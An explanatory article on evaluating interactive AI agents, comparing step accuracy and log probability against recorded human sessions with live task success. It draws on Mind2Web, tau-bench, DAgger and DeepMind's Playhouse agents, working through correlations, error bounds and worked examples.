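# Judging interactive AI agents by matching recorded human actions or by live task success

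## The two measures and how each is computed

An interactive AI agent is a program that carries out a task through a series of actions. It may click through a website, tap on a phone, move a robot arm, or talk with a customer while it changes records in a database. Most current agents run on a large language model, often one that also reads screenshots. Researchers score them in two main ways. They can take a log of a person doing the task and count how often the agent picks the same action at the same point, or they can let the agent act and check whether the task gets done. Papers often call either measure a "success rate", but they measure different things, and agents can rank differently on the two.

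Suppose the task is to book a double room in Lisbon for the nights of 12 and 13 May at no more than 120 euros a night. A person does this on a hotel website in six steps while software logs the session: type "Lisbon", pick the dates, click Search, tick a price filter, open a hotel, click Reserve. To score an agent against the log, a program shows it the page the person saw at each step, along with the person's earlier actions, and records the action the agent chooses next. The agent matches the person at every step except the fourth, where it chooses to sort the results by price instead of ticking the filter. It therefore matches five steps of six, or 83%, and fails the session as a whole. The program doesn't carry out the agent's choices, so after the mismatch it shows the page that followed the person's click.

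In the live test, the same agent gets a browser and a test copy of the site. It searches, sorts by price, opens a suitable hotel and reserves a room. A program checks the booking database, finds the right room on the right dates at an allowed price, and records a success. If the agent's one miss against the recording had been a wrong date, it would still have scored 83% on that measure, but the same error in the live test would have produced an unusable booking and counted as a failure.

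### Scoring against a recording

A recorded session is a log of what a person saw and did while carrying out a task. Researchers keep these logs out of training and use them for testing. The action the person took at a given step is the reference action. *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) is a widely used collection of such sessions, covering 2,350 tasks that paid workers carried out on 137 real websites, with an average of 7.3 actions per task. Each step contains a snapshot of the page, the element the person chose (such as a button or text box) and the operation (clicking, typing or selecting from a menu). The researchers discarded 61 of the original 2,411 tasks and cut superfluous steps from 187 of the rest, so the reference actions are a cleaned-up version of what people did.

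Step accuracy is the basic score:

step accuracy = steps where the predicted action matches the reference action ÷ all steps

Scores from many sessions can be averaged over steps or over sessions. If an agent gets both steps right in a two-step session and four right in an eight-step session, averaging over steps gives 60%, while averaging over sessions gives 75%. Sager, Meyer and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*, found that most work on computer-use agents averages over sessions, as *Mind2Web* did.

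The rule for what counts as a match matters at least as much. *Mind2Web* requires both the element and the operation to be right. *SkillLens* (2026), which tests on the same data, states this rule in more detail: a step scores 1 if the agent picks an acceptable element and its operation contains the same words as the reference, and 0 otherwise. For phones, *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) accepts a tap anywhere inside the recorded element's box and a scroll in the recorded direction, but requires typed text to be identical. It also reports a looser score that compares only the type of action. On the paper's own recordings, the model GLM-4.5v scores 86.8% under the loose rule and 73.0% under the strict one. *ElderBench* (2026), a benchmark of phone agents for older adults, accepts taps up to 50 pixels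 off and approximate text matches.

In one example from Qu and colleagues, an agent repeatedly attempted the same step of a task with the instruction "Search for hotels in London". The scoring program marked a mismatch in one attempt, when the agent pressed Enter to run the search, and a match in another, when it scrolled down the results. These marks don't show whether pressing Enter would have done any harm.

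Offline task success applies the same matching to whole sessions:

offline task success = sessions where every step matches ÷ all sessions

This is a harsh standard. The agent with the best step accuracy in *Mind2Web*, tested on new tasks from familiar websites, matched 52.0% of steps but only 5.2% of complete sessions. If every session had seven steps and misses were independent, it would have matched about 1% of sessions (0.52⁷). The actual rate is higher, presumably because misses cluster in hard sessions and short sessions have fewer steps to miss. Sager and colleagues treat offline task success as a lower bound on live success, since offline scoring counts any other valid route as a failure. In the phone tests of *UItron* (2025), live success was consistently higher than offline success.

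Log probability is a graded version of step accuracy. An agent built on a neural network typically gives each possible action a probability, and the score is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what the person did:

log probability = (1 ÷ T) × Σ log π(aₜ | hₜ)

Here T is the number of recorded steps, aₜ is the reference action at step t, hₜ is everything the person had seen and done up to that point, and π(aₜ | hₜ) is the probability the agent gives to aₜ. The score is never above zero, and closer to zero is better. An agent that gives the recorded click a probability of 0.6 scores −0.51 on that step, and one that gives it 0.3 scores −1.20. Step accuracy would score both agents the same on that step if the click was each one's top choice.

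Behavioural cloning, a common way to train agents, uses the same quantity. The agent learns by predicting what people did in recorded sessions, much as a language model learns by predicting the next word. *Data Quality in Imitation Learning* (2023) gives the standard training loss as the average of −log π over the recorded actions, which is the formula above with its sign flipped. Log probability on unseen sessions therefore measures how well the training met its objective. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) states that the method assumes the person in the recording acted optimally.

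### Live evaluation and its three forms

In a live evaluation the agent's own actions determine what it sees next. There is no reference action to match.

live task success = tasks the agent completes ÷ tasks it attempts

A program, a model or a person may judge whether the agent completed the task. Regardless of who judges, "live" can refer to three quite different tests, depending on whether and how the agent interacts with a user.

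Many live tests have no user. The agent receives an instruction and works alone, and a program then inspects the result. *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests agents on individual parts of web pages, checks only the committed end state. An agent that opens the right menu but never confirms the selection gets no credit. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) restores its business software to a fixed snapshot before each task and queries the software or its database afterward. It also runs the check beforehand to make sure that an agent cannot pass by doing nothing. On real websites, where researchers cannot inspect the database, human evaluators who never talk to the agent often decide whether it succeeded.

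Other tests add a simulated user, usually a language model instructed to play a customer. The best-known example is τ-bench, a set of 115 retail and 50 airline service tasks. According to *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), an agent succeeds at a task only if the final database is identical to the one correct outcome and the agent's replies contain all the information the task calls for. The simulated customer also affects the score. With GPT-4o as the agent, Seshadri and colleagues got a success rate of 67.0% when Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did.

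Finally, the user can be a real person. In DeepMind's *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022), people gave instructions to an agent in a virtual house and judged how well it did. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues replaced τ-bench's simulated customer with 451 people. These participants played a role from a written brief, so their situation still differed from that of a customer whose own flight is at stake.

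Results from one of these tests may not carry over to the next. An agent that works alone has the full instruction from the start, whereas one that serves a customer may have to ask for the details over several turns. Zhou and colleagues also found that a simulated customer can be easier to serve than a real one. A high score with no user is therefore weak evidence that an agent can serve simulated customers, and a high score with simulated customers is not yet evidence that it can serve real people.

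### The practical case for each measure

Once the sessions are recorded, researchers pay only for computing when they test another agent. Even that can be expensive, and Deng and colleagues ran GPT-4 on just 50 tasks per test set to stay within budget. Recordings also stay the same between tests, whereas a live app can change its content, require a fresh login or keep changes that an earlier test made to the account. *ElderBench* includes a recorded test set for these reasons. Because the agent never acts, it cannot break anything, so researchers can record on real sites where they would not want to run an experimental agent.

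Recorded tests also give a score for every step. *OpenCUA* (2025), a project on desktop agents, introduced a recorded test partly because live benchmarks give a sparse and noisy signal, with one result for a whole attempt. A seven-step recording gives seven scores and shows where the agent's actions differed from the person's. Log probability is even more convenient because it is available throughout training and helps researchers decide when to stop.

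Live tests measure the outcome people want. Someone who needs a hotel room does not care whether the agent's clicks match another guest's. Sager and colleagues recommend task success as the main measure because a single error can ruin a long task while barely lowering step accuracy. In a twenty-step task, one error lowers it by five percentage points.

Live testing is expensive because someone has to build an environment that resets cleanly or pay people to take part. DeepMind's tests with real users took about 2,200 five-minute episodes for each agent, or more than 180 hours of interaction. Results also vary between runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran six agent configurations on the same software-repair tasks ten times each, and single-run success rates varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. Scores on a single task can vary much more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026),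 a test of office work in business software, the model Qwen scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another. A live test outside a sandbox can also do harm, since an agent on the real hotel site could charge a card or cancel a stranger's stay.

Sager and colleagues advise reporting both measures where possible, with step accuracy as a reproducible proxy and live success as the measure of what the agent can do. Step accuracy is a better proxy the more closely the two scores correlate.

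### Correlation and sampling error

Researchers usually compare the two measures by computing their correlation across several agents. Qu and colleagues published both measures for six models. Step accuracy here is an average over five collections of phone recordings, and live task success comes from AndroidWorld, a live phone test with no user.

| Model | Step accuracy (%) | Live task success (%) |
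|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct | 56.7 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 60.4 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 54.5 | 52.0 |
| UI-Venus-Navi-72B | 74.1 | 65.9 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 65.5 | 66.4 |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 71.0 | 67.0 |

The Pearson correlation, r, measures how close the points lie to a straight line:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) ÷ √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

where x and y are an agent's two scores and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all agents. It runs from −1 to 1, and here it is 0.69. Squaring it gives R², the share of the variation in one score that a straight-line fit on the other accounts for. That is 0.48, so about half of the variation in live success goes along with step accuracy. Neither number depends on the scores being at the same level: an agent could score 30 points lower live than offline in every case and r would still be 1.

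Spearman's correlation, ρ, uses only the rankings. With no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between an agent's two ranks and n is the number of agents. The squared differences add up to 12 here, which gives ρ = 0.66. Six agents are very few, though. Two unrelated rankings of six would produce a value at least this far from zero more than one time in ten.

A ranking inversion is a pair of agents in which one has higher step accuracy and the other has a higher live success rate. Four of the fifteen pairs in the table are inversions. UI-Venus-Navi-72B beats GUI-Owl-7B by almost nine points on the recordings but loses by half a point live, and a live gap that small could easily be luck. Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct beats Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking by two points on the recordings but loses by 39 live, which is too large a gap to be luck in any test of reasonable size.

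What counts as luck depends on the number of tasks. If an agent succeeds at a share p of n independent tasks, the standard error of that share is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

For 40 tasks at 10% success, the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 40) = 0.047, or about 4.7 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way (Miller, 2024, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*), so four successes in 40 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 19%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) showed in simulations that these intervals are too narrow for tests with fewer than a few hundred tasks. The formula also gives a standard error of zero for an agent that fails all 40 tasks. The paper recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which runs from about 4% to 23% in this example.

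The difference between two agents' success rates is noisier than either rate alone. If one agent succeeds at 10% of 40 tasks and another at 20% of 40 different tasks, the standard error of the ten-point gap is about 7.9 points. Running both agents on the same tasks and comparing them task by task usually shrinks that error, because both tend to fail on the hard ones. Repeating each task several times reduces the error from randomness in the agents' behaviour, but not the error from which tasks happen to be in the test.

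Step accuracy looks much more precise because a few hundred sessions contain thousands of steps. But steps from the same session are not independent, and the simple formula overstates the precision when they tend to go right or wrong together. Miller recommends correcting for this clustering. The correction tripled the standard error in one reading test with many questions about each passage.

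## Why the two scores can disagree

Step accuracy can understate an agent's live performance because an action that differs from the person's isn't always a mistake. It can also overstate live performance because the recording doesn't show what a mistake would have led to. The size of each effect depends on the agent, so researchers can't correct for them by adding or subtracting a constant, and the two scores can rank agents differently.

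### Valid alternatives

A valid alternative is an action that advances the task but differs from the one the recorded person took, such as sorting hotels by price instead of ticking a price filter. Web pages and phone screens often offer several valid alternatives, but a recorded test usually accepts only the recorded action.

Suppose two agents attempt eight-step tasks. Agent A takes a valid action 95% of the time, but only 60% of its valid actions match the recorded human action. Agent B matches the human action 90% of the time, and all its mismatches are real errors.

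| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid actions | 95% | 90% |
| Step accuracy | 0.95 × 0.60 = 57% | 90% |
| Offline task success | 0.57⁸ ≈ 1% | 0.90⁸ ≈ 43% |
| Live task success | 0.95⁸ ≈ 66% | 0.90⁸ ≈ 43% |

B scores 33 points higher than the other agent in step accuracy but 23 points lower in live task success. B's offline and live task success are the same because it never takes a valid action that differs from the recorded one, which the recorded test would count as wrong.

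The calculation assumes that an agent is equally reliable at every step, whatever happened before, and that one real error makes the task fail. It also assumes that a valid alternative leaves as many steps to go as the person's action did. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same two assumptions about reliability and errors to work out how long a task an agent can handle. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, its chance of finishing the task falls below one half after about ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p) steps. That is 7 steps at 90%, 14 at 95% and 69 at 99%. Near the top of the scale, a difference of a few points in step accuracy therefore matters far more in live tasks than it appears to in a table of step accuracies.

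Log probability also penalises valid alternatives. Suppose people split 60 to 40 between two equally good buttons. An agent that predicts this split exactly, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, averages a log probability of −0.67. An agent that gives the first button 0.99 and the second 0.01 averages −1.85, though it would do just as well on the live task. If each agent's most probable button counts as its prediction, both have a step accuracy of 60% on this screen, and no agent can do better. The same ambiguity makes a match only a partly checkable reward for training desktop agents, because a mismatch does not show whether the action was wrong.

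### Distribution shift and compounding error

Distribution shift is the difference between the pages the person reached and the pages the agent's own actions lead to. If the agent is less reliable on unfamiliar pages, one mistake makes the next more likely. This is called compounding error.

Valid actions can also cause a shift. Suppose Agent A is still 95% reliable on the person's route, but only 85% reliable once it has taken a different one. Its live success falls from 66% to about 37%, below Agent B's 43%. Agent B's result doesn't change, because it leaves the route only by making an error that already ruins the task. Agent A's step accuracy stays at 57%, because the recorded test returns it to the person's route after every mismatch, so testers can't distinguish the two versions of Agent A from the recordings alone.

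The agent also sees a different history in a recorded test than in live use. Lu, Ye and colleagues (2025) point out in *UI-S1* that the usual recorded test for phone agents supplies the person's screens and actions, whereas an agent in use has a history of its own actions and reasoning. They trained the same model with each kind of history. It solved 14.9% of the live AndroidWorld tasks before this training, 15.7% after training with the person's history, and 30.4% after training with its own. The better method also rewarded actions for what they made possible later, so the history may not explain the whole difference.

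Sinha and colleagues isolated the effect of past errors with a simple task. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number in a dictionary supplied in the prompt, and added that number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, yet even the best had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with a set in which they controlled the share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were on turn 100, even though the score for that turn counted only whether they had updated the total correctly.

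A recorded test corresponds to the version of this experiment with no errors in the history, so it would miss the effect. The effect also appeared in larger models, but not in models that reasoned at length before answering. It is therefore less of a concern for current reasoning agents than for older agents that answered directly, although a reasoning agent's mistakes can still take it to pages it handles badly.

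Sometimes the information that helps an agent most on recordings harms it live. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car that learns from a human driver to stop at a yellow light. A driver who is braking is almost always still braking a moment later, so the previous action is an excellent predictor of the next. A program that relies on it will do well on unseen recordings. But if the program brakes by mistake on the road, it will keep braking because it has learned to repeat the previous action and not when to release the brake.

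### Recovery from mistakes

A recorded test returns to the person's route after a mismatch, so the agent never has to recover from its own mistakes. An agent that would notice a wrong date and change it gets the same score as one that would go ahead and pay.

If Agent B could catch and undo half its errors, each step would end up right 95% of the time, and its live success would rise from 43% to 66%, the level Agent A started from. With the same ability, Agent A would reach 82%. Neither agent's step accuracy would change. Careful behaviour can even lower step accuracy, because scrolling up to check the dates before clicking Reserve counts as a mismatch if the recorded person clicked straight away.

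Recordings of people who are good at a task also contain few examples of recovering from mistakes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained a program to play Super Mario Bros. by copying a near-perfect planning program. The planner always jumped well before an obstacle. The imitator sometimes got stuck against one, a position it had never seen in training. Extra recordings of the planner didn't help, and a test on such recordings would never have included that position.

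The same gap exists in driving tests that compare a program's planned path with the one a person drove. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) write that such comparisons often fail to measure, among other things, how well the program recovers from its own mistakes.

### Trivial and decisive actions

Step accuracy gives every action the same weight. An agent whose only miss is leaving open a banner that covers nothing important scores the same as one whose only miss is entering a wrong date.

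The problem is worse when software records actions many times a second, because most of those actions continue what the person was already doing. If a driver changes pedals twice in 100 moments, a program that always repeats the driver's previous action matches 98 of them. Driving on its own, it would never change pedals. DeepMind's recordings in its virtual house also contain mostly routine movement and few of the actions a task depends on.

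Researchers could give decisive steps more weight, but they would first need to know which steps are decisive. Closing the banner, for example, matters if the banner covers the Reserve button. Someone would have to judge what each action would lead to or try it in a live environment, and either would lose much of the convenience of using a recording.

### Errors in the recordings

Recorded human actions include mistakes, because people misread instructions, click the wrong link and wander around a site before they find what they need. If 5% of the reference actions are wrong, an agent that always acts correctly can match at most 95% of steps. If the errors are independent, it would match every step in only about 66% of eight-step sessions. An agent that has learned people's habitual mistakes can score higher than the correct agent on both step and session matching.

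Cleaning the recordings carefully, as *Mind2Web* does, helps. But trimming a detour can also remove the moment when the person noticed a mistake and went back, which makes examples of recovery even rarer. Live tests can contain errors too, for instance when the checking program accepts only one of several good outcomes, but they don't require the agent to follow the recorded route.

### How mismatches turn into live failures

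Ross and colleagues' proofs contain an equation that shows how most of these mechanisms fit together. Let a task have T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let J be the expected total cost of a live attempt. Then

J(agent) − J(person) = Σ E[Δₜ(s)]

The sum runs over the T steps, and s is a situation that the agent itself reaches at step t. Δₜ(s) is the rise in expected cost if the agent takes that one step and the person does the rest, compared with the person taking over right away. The equation comes from considering a run in which the agent acts for the first few steps and then hands over to the person. Moving the handover from just before step t to just after it changes the expected cost by the average of Δₜ(s). Moving it from the start of the task to the end replaces the person with the agent, so these changes add up to the difference in expected cost between the two.

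Step accuracy replaces Δ with 1 for any mismatch and 0 for any match. But Δ is zero when a different action is equally good or the action doesn't matter, large when the action spoils the task, and negative when the agent avoids a mistake the person would have made. Step accuracy also averages over the situations the person reached, rather than those the agent reaches, as the equation requires.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much the second substitution can cost. Let e be the share of the person's situations in which the imitator chooses a different action, which is one minus its step accuracy. Then

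J(imitator) ≤ J(person) + eT²

The reasoning is simplest if the person always acts the same way in the same situation. The imitator stays on the person's path until its first mismatch, so its chance of leaving the path at a given step is at most its error rate there. These error rates add up to eT, so its chance of ever leaving the path is at most eT. After leaving, it can lose at most 1 per remaining step, or T in total. Multiplying eT by T gives the bound, eT².

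With an error rate of 1%, the extra cost is at most 1 in a task of 10 steps and 25 in a task of 50. In a task of 100 steps the limit is 100, which is no better than failing at every step. The bound is a worst case, but some problems show this quadratic growth. Ross and colleagues cite an example in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. If there are two possible values, a mistake switches the program to the wrong one, where it stays until another mistake switches it back. With an error rate of 1%, the program gets 1 item in 100 wrong on average if it always sees the correct previous item. If it sees its own previous output instead, it gets about 29 in 100 wrong, according to their formula.

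The square appears because the possible loss grows with the length of the task. If the only loss is failing the task as a whole, the most an agent can lose is 1, and the same reasoning limits the extra chance of failure to eT. An agent that copies someone who always succeeds therefore succeeds at least 1 − eT of the time. Agent B is guaranteed only 20% success, because it makes 0.8 mismatches in an average session. Agent A averages 3.4 mismatches, so the formula guarantees it nothing, yet A does better. High step accuracy ensures live success only when mismatches are rare over a whole session, and an agent with low step accuracy can still succeed.

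### Collecting corrections where the agent goes wrong

Ross and colleagues proposed to train the agent on the situations it will actually meet. Their method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), works as follows:

1. Train an agent on recordings of the expert.
2. Let the agent act, and note the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the earlier data, train again on everything, and repeat from step 2.

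In early rounds the expert may take some of the actions, so a poor agent doesn't fill the data with irrelevant situations. At the end, the researchers keep the agent that does best in validation.

The limit on the extra cost is then roughly uTε, where ε is the lowest error rate a single agent could achieve on all the situations collected, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the limit grows only in proportion to T, but if one wrong action can spoil everything that follows, u can be as large as T and the improvement disappears. The guarantee also requires enough rounds of training and a loss function with a suitable shape, and ε may be higher than the error rate on the expert's own situations.

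In the racing game Super Tux Kart, the test track floats in space, so a kart that steers badly falls off. An imitator trained only on a human's laps did not fall less often when given more laps, because the laps were similar and contained no near-falls. With DAgger, it stopped falling after 15 rounds of about one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., where stages were 4,200 to 4,300 units long, an agent trained with DAgger travelled about 3,000 units on average and learned to get past the obstacles that had trapped the plain imitator.

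The gain was smaller in a handwriting test, where the program read words one letter at a time and used its previous guess as a clue to the next letter. It identified 83.6% of characters correctly when trained with the correct previous letter and 85.5% when trained with DAgger. The previous guess was only a small part of the input, so a wrong one had little effect.

DAgger is a training method, but the same idea would improve a test. People could judge the actions an agent takes in the situations its own actions lead to. This takes a lot of work, because someone has to judge new situations for every agent. It is also hard to do well. Spencer and colleagues note that a person who labels driving data this way has to give quick steering corrections without seeing them take effect.

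### When recordings are enough

The quadratic bound describes the worst case, so imitation can still work well. Spencer and colleagues classify problems by whether the agent can reproduce the expert and by how many of the possible situations the recordings cover. If the agent can reproduce the expert, enough data will drive its errors toward zero, and behavioural cloning works. They found that the standard benchmarks of the time were all of this easy kind, which helps explain why researchers who used them saw little compounding error.

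If the agent can't reproduce the expert's behaviour, perhaps because it lacks information the expert had, the result depends on which situations the expert visits. If the expert never visits some of the situations the agent gets into, quadratic growth may be unavoidable without new corrections. If the expert visits all of them at least occasionally, behavioural cloning falls short of the expert by at most CuTe, where C is the largest ratio of how often the agent visits a situation to how often the expert does. Spencer and colleagues suspect that many real problems belong to this middle group, and they propose using a simulator and the existing recordings to correct for the shift.

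Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that an agent trained with log loss (negative log probability) can need no more recorded sessions for long tasks than for short ones. This challenges a premise of the older analysis, which took the error rate per step as given as tasks got longer. Longer recordings also contain more steps to learn from, so the error rate can fall.

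A simplified version of the argument treats a whole session as one example. Suppose there are a million candidate agents, one of which behaves exactly like the person, and training picks one that matches all of 1,000 recorded sessions. A candidate that departs from the person at some point in a fraction q of sessions has a (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of matching all 1,000. With a million candidates, there is a 95% chance that the chosen agent departs from the person in at most ln(1,000,000 ÷ 0.05) ÷ 1,000, or about 1.7%, of new sessions. This bound doesn't depend on the number of steps in a session. The same reasoning can be extended, using log loss, to agents that assign probabilities to actions.

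The result has four conditions:

- The person's behaviour must be among those the agent could learn, which theorists call realizability.
- The agent must use the same parameters at every step. With a separate set for each step, there would be more to learn in a longer task.
- The total reward must have a fixed range, as it does when the only question is whether the task succeeds. If rewards add up over the steps, the error grows in proportion to T.
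- The person must always act the same way in the same situation. If people vary, the error shrinks more slowly as sessions are added, and with rewards that add up over the steps, the number of sessions needed again grows with the square of T.

Foster and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the agent, a method such as DAgger can't improve on log loss in general. So behavioural cloning is a sounder way to train than the quadratic bound suggests.

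Log probability may still rank agents incorrectly. The fourth condition is doubtful for computer use, where two people with the same task often click different things. The theorem also applies only to agents that learned by minimising log loss on the person's recordings. An agent that learned by trial and error may have found its own good ways to do a task, so, like Agent A, it can predict people badly and still complete the task.

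### Continuous actions

The argument about whole sessions depends on the agent being able to match the person's action exactly. It can do this with buttons and menus, but a steering angle can take any value in a range, so even an excellent imitator will hardly ever reproduce it exactly. Tests of such agents instead measure the distance from the person's action. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that a small distance on recordings can grow exponentially when the agent is running live.

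The two scores can disagree even in systems that look easy to control, where the expert acts smoothly and predictably and disturbances die away quickly, both when nobody acts and when the expert is in control. The imitator sees only recordings and doesn't know exactly how the system responds to actions. In some such problems, its error on the expert's data is small, but its loss when it acts live is larger by a factor of about 1.05 to the power of the number of steps, up to a ceiling. That factor is about 11 for 50 steps and 131 for 100.

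The proof uses two systems that look identical in the expert's recordings but respond differently in a direction the expert never explores. An imitator that matches the expert in the recorded directions would need to act differently in the unexplored one for each system, so whatever it does there will make at least one of them unstable. A small initial error then grows at every step. Doing nothing would keep both systems stable but would imitate the expert poorly.

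This result applies to imitators that are smooth, keep no memory of earlier steps, and add either no random noise or the same noise in every situation. It need not hold for more complex ones. In a simulation of such a system, planning several actions at a time prevented the exponential growth. Diffusion policies, which build an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, also did better than ordinary behavioural cloning. But if the system is unstable without the expert's control, the factor can be as large as 2 to the power of the number of steps, whatever the learning method.

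In the same simulation, as Simchowitz and colleagues trained an ordinary imitator, its error on unseen recordings fell, but it performed worse live. Random actions performed better live than any of the learned agents, because the system damped their effects before they could accumulate. The researchers had built this system to be as hard as possible for imitators, so it doesn't show how often robots run into the problem. They also proved that behavioural cloning avoids exponential growth in error when the expert's recordings cover a wide enough range of situations around the usual path, but a driver who never drifts out of the lane provides few such situations.

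## DeepMind's Playhouse: predicting human actions against helping a live human

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tested how well agents predicted human actions and how well the same agents helped live humans. It ran the tests in the Playhouse, a simulated 3D house whose rooms, furniture and objects change from session to session. Two players each control a robot in the house. The setter looks around and types a question or a request, such as to move a book from the floor to a blue bookshelf. The solver types an answer or carries out the request.

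Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues described the house and its recordings in *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021). Pairs of people played five-minute episodes totalling almost three years, and the setters gave about 779,000 different instructions. Some setters chose their requests freely, while others received a general prompt, such as to ask whether some object exists, and made up the details.

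The team trained an agent called MIA (Multimodal Interactive Agent) to play the solver. It sees a small image of the room, reads what the setter types, and chooses movements 15 times a second. MIA learned mainly by behavioural cloning, but it was also trained to tell whether an image and a piece of text came from the same recording. People then took the setter's role and reported whether each interaction with MIA had succeeded. MIA succeeded more than 70% of the time, about three quarters of the human solvers' success rate.

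### Better agents that predicted people worse

The two measures had already given different results in the Playroom, a smaller version of the house. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) compared four main agents there. The simplest used only behavioural cloning, and the second added exercises in recognising objects and matching images to text. The other two also had interactive training, in which one agent played the setter and another the solver. A separate network learned to tell the solver's play from human play, and the solver earned a reward when its play looked human.

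| Training | Success rate, judged by people (%) |
|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 20.1 |
| With extra exercises | 37.3 |
| With extra exercises and interactive training | 46.8 |
| The same, partly with replayed human setters | 57.0 |

The two agents with interactive training gave lower log probabilities to the human solvers' movements than the two without it, so at least four of the six possible pairs were ranking inversions. The success rates had margins of error of about one percentage point, so luck can't explain the pattern. These rates come from videos of the agents responding to replayed human setters, but live sessions with people produced the same order and similar rates (59.0% for the best agent).

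Interactive training, unlike behavioural cloning, let the solver practise in situations that its own actions had created. The log probability that the solver assigns to a person's recorded actions does not measure the benefit of this practice.

In 2021 the team found that "drastically overfit models can perform better". A model overfits when it learns details of its training recordings that don't carry over to new ones, so its predictions on unseen recordings get worse. The usual remedy is to stop training when the error on unseen recordings is lowest. People judged agents stopped at that point to be worse "without exception" than agents trained for longer.

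That result partly reflects how the team measured error, which was to add together the errors in predicting movements, predicting words and matching images to text. The word and matching errors rose with long training, but the movement error stayed fairly flat and showed little or no overfitting. Stopping at the lowest total may therefore have cut short the agent's learning of movement. The finding is stronger evidence against the combined training objective than against log probability for movements alone.

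Some changes to MIA's design also improved log probability but made the agent worse at its tasks. In other cases, performance changed but prediction error barely did. For example, total error on unseen recordings differed little between models ranging from 5 million to 121 million parameters, yet people rated the larger models clearly higher. More training data improved both scores.

### The 2022 comparison

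*Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* compared several measures across variants of MIA that differed in size, training data and design. The standard for comparison was live evaluation, in which real people played the setter. Each five-minute episode contained 3.5 instructions on average, so about 2,200 episodes per agent tested each one on about 7,700 instructions.

The first alternative was log probability on unseen human recordings. The second was a set of scripted tests, in which a program gives a fixed type of instruction, such as to put one named object next to another, and checks the result. The agent acts live in these tests, but without a real user. The third was a new method, the Standardised Test Suite, which starts from human recordings but lets the agent act.

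| Measure | Spearman correlation with live success | Approximate 95% interval | Pairs of agents in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability | 0.46 | 0.0 to 0.8 | 1 in 3 |
| Scripted tests | 0.64 | 0.3 to 0.8 | 1 in 4 |
| Standardised Test Suite | 0.81 | 0.6 to 0.9 | 1 in 5 |

The correlations are DeepMind's, and the other two columns are rough calculations from them. The p-values reported with the first two correlations, 0.045 and 0.003, imply that the team compared about 19 agents, so the intervals are calculated using that number. The last column assumes that the scores are roughly normally distributed.

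With so few agents, the intervals are wide and overlap, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no relationship between log probability and live success to a fairly strong one. The agents were also closely related, and they included deliberately weakened versions, such as one that could not see and one trained on a sixteenth of the data. Such versions can raise a correlation because they score low on almost any measure. The correlation among the good agents, which researchers most need to tell apart, could be weaker than 0.46.

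### Why log probability separated only the weak agents

In DeepMind's plot of the two scores, many of the best agents have log probabilities close to the highest any agent reached, but they differ in how well they help people. Log probability was therefore useful mainly for identifying poor agents.

According to the team, this is because most recorded actions matter little to the task. Players in the 2021 recordings were idle 69% of the time on average, and each idle moment counts as a "do nothing" action that the agent must predict. Each of these has the same weight in the average prediction score as grasping the object the setter asked for.

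A rough calculation shows that a small improvement in predicting idle moments can raise an agent's total log probability more than learning to pick up the right object. An instruction took 39 seconds on average, which is about 580 decisions at 15 per second, and about 400 of those would be idle. Suppose the task depends on a single grasp. If an agent raises the probability it gives the person's grasp from 0.1 to 0.9, its total log probability rises by ln(0.9 ÷ 0.1), or 2.2. If it instead raises the probability it gives each idle moment from 0.95 to 0.96, the total rises by 400 × ln(0.96 ÷ 0.95), or 4.2, which is almost twice as much.

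A very weak agent also predicts poorly in ordinary moments. An agent that can't see, for example, can't tell when a person will turn to avoid a table. Once agents have learned these routines, the remaining differences between them are in a few decisive actions that hardly affect the average. Some error is also impossible to remove because people vary. One person may grasp a cup a fifth of a second, or three decisions, later than another and do the job just as well.

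Recomputing log probability without the idle moments would directly test this explanation. It might improve the correlation, but the score would still come from situations that people reached, and would still penalise valid actions that differ from the recorded ones.

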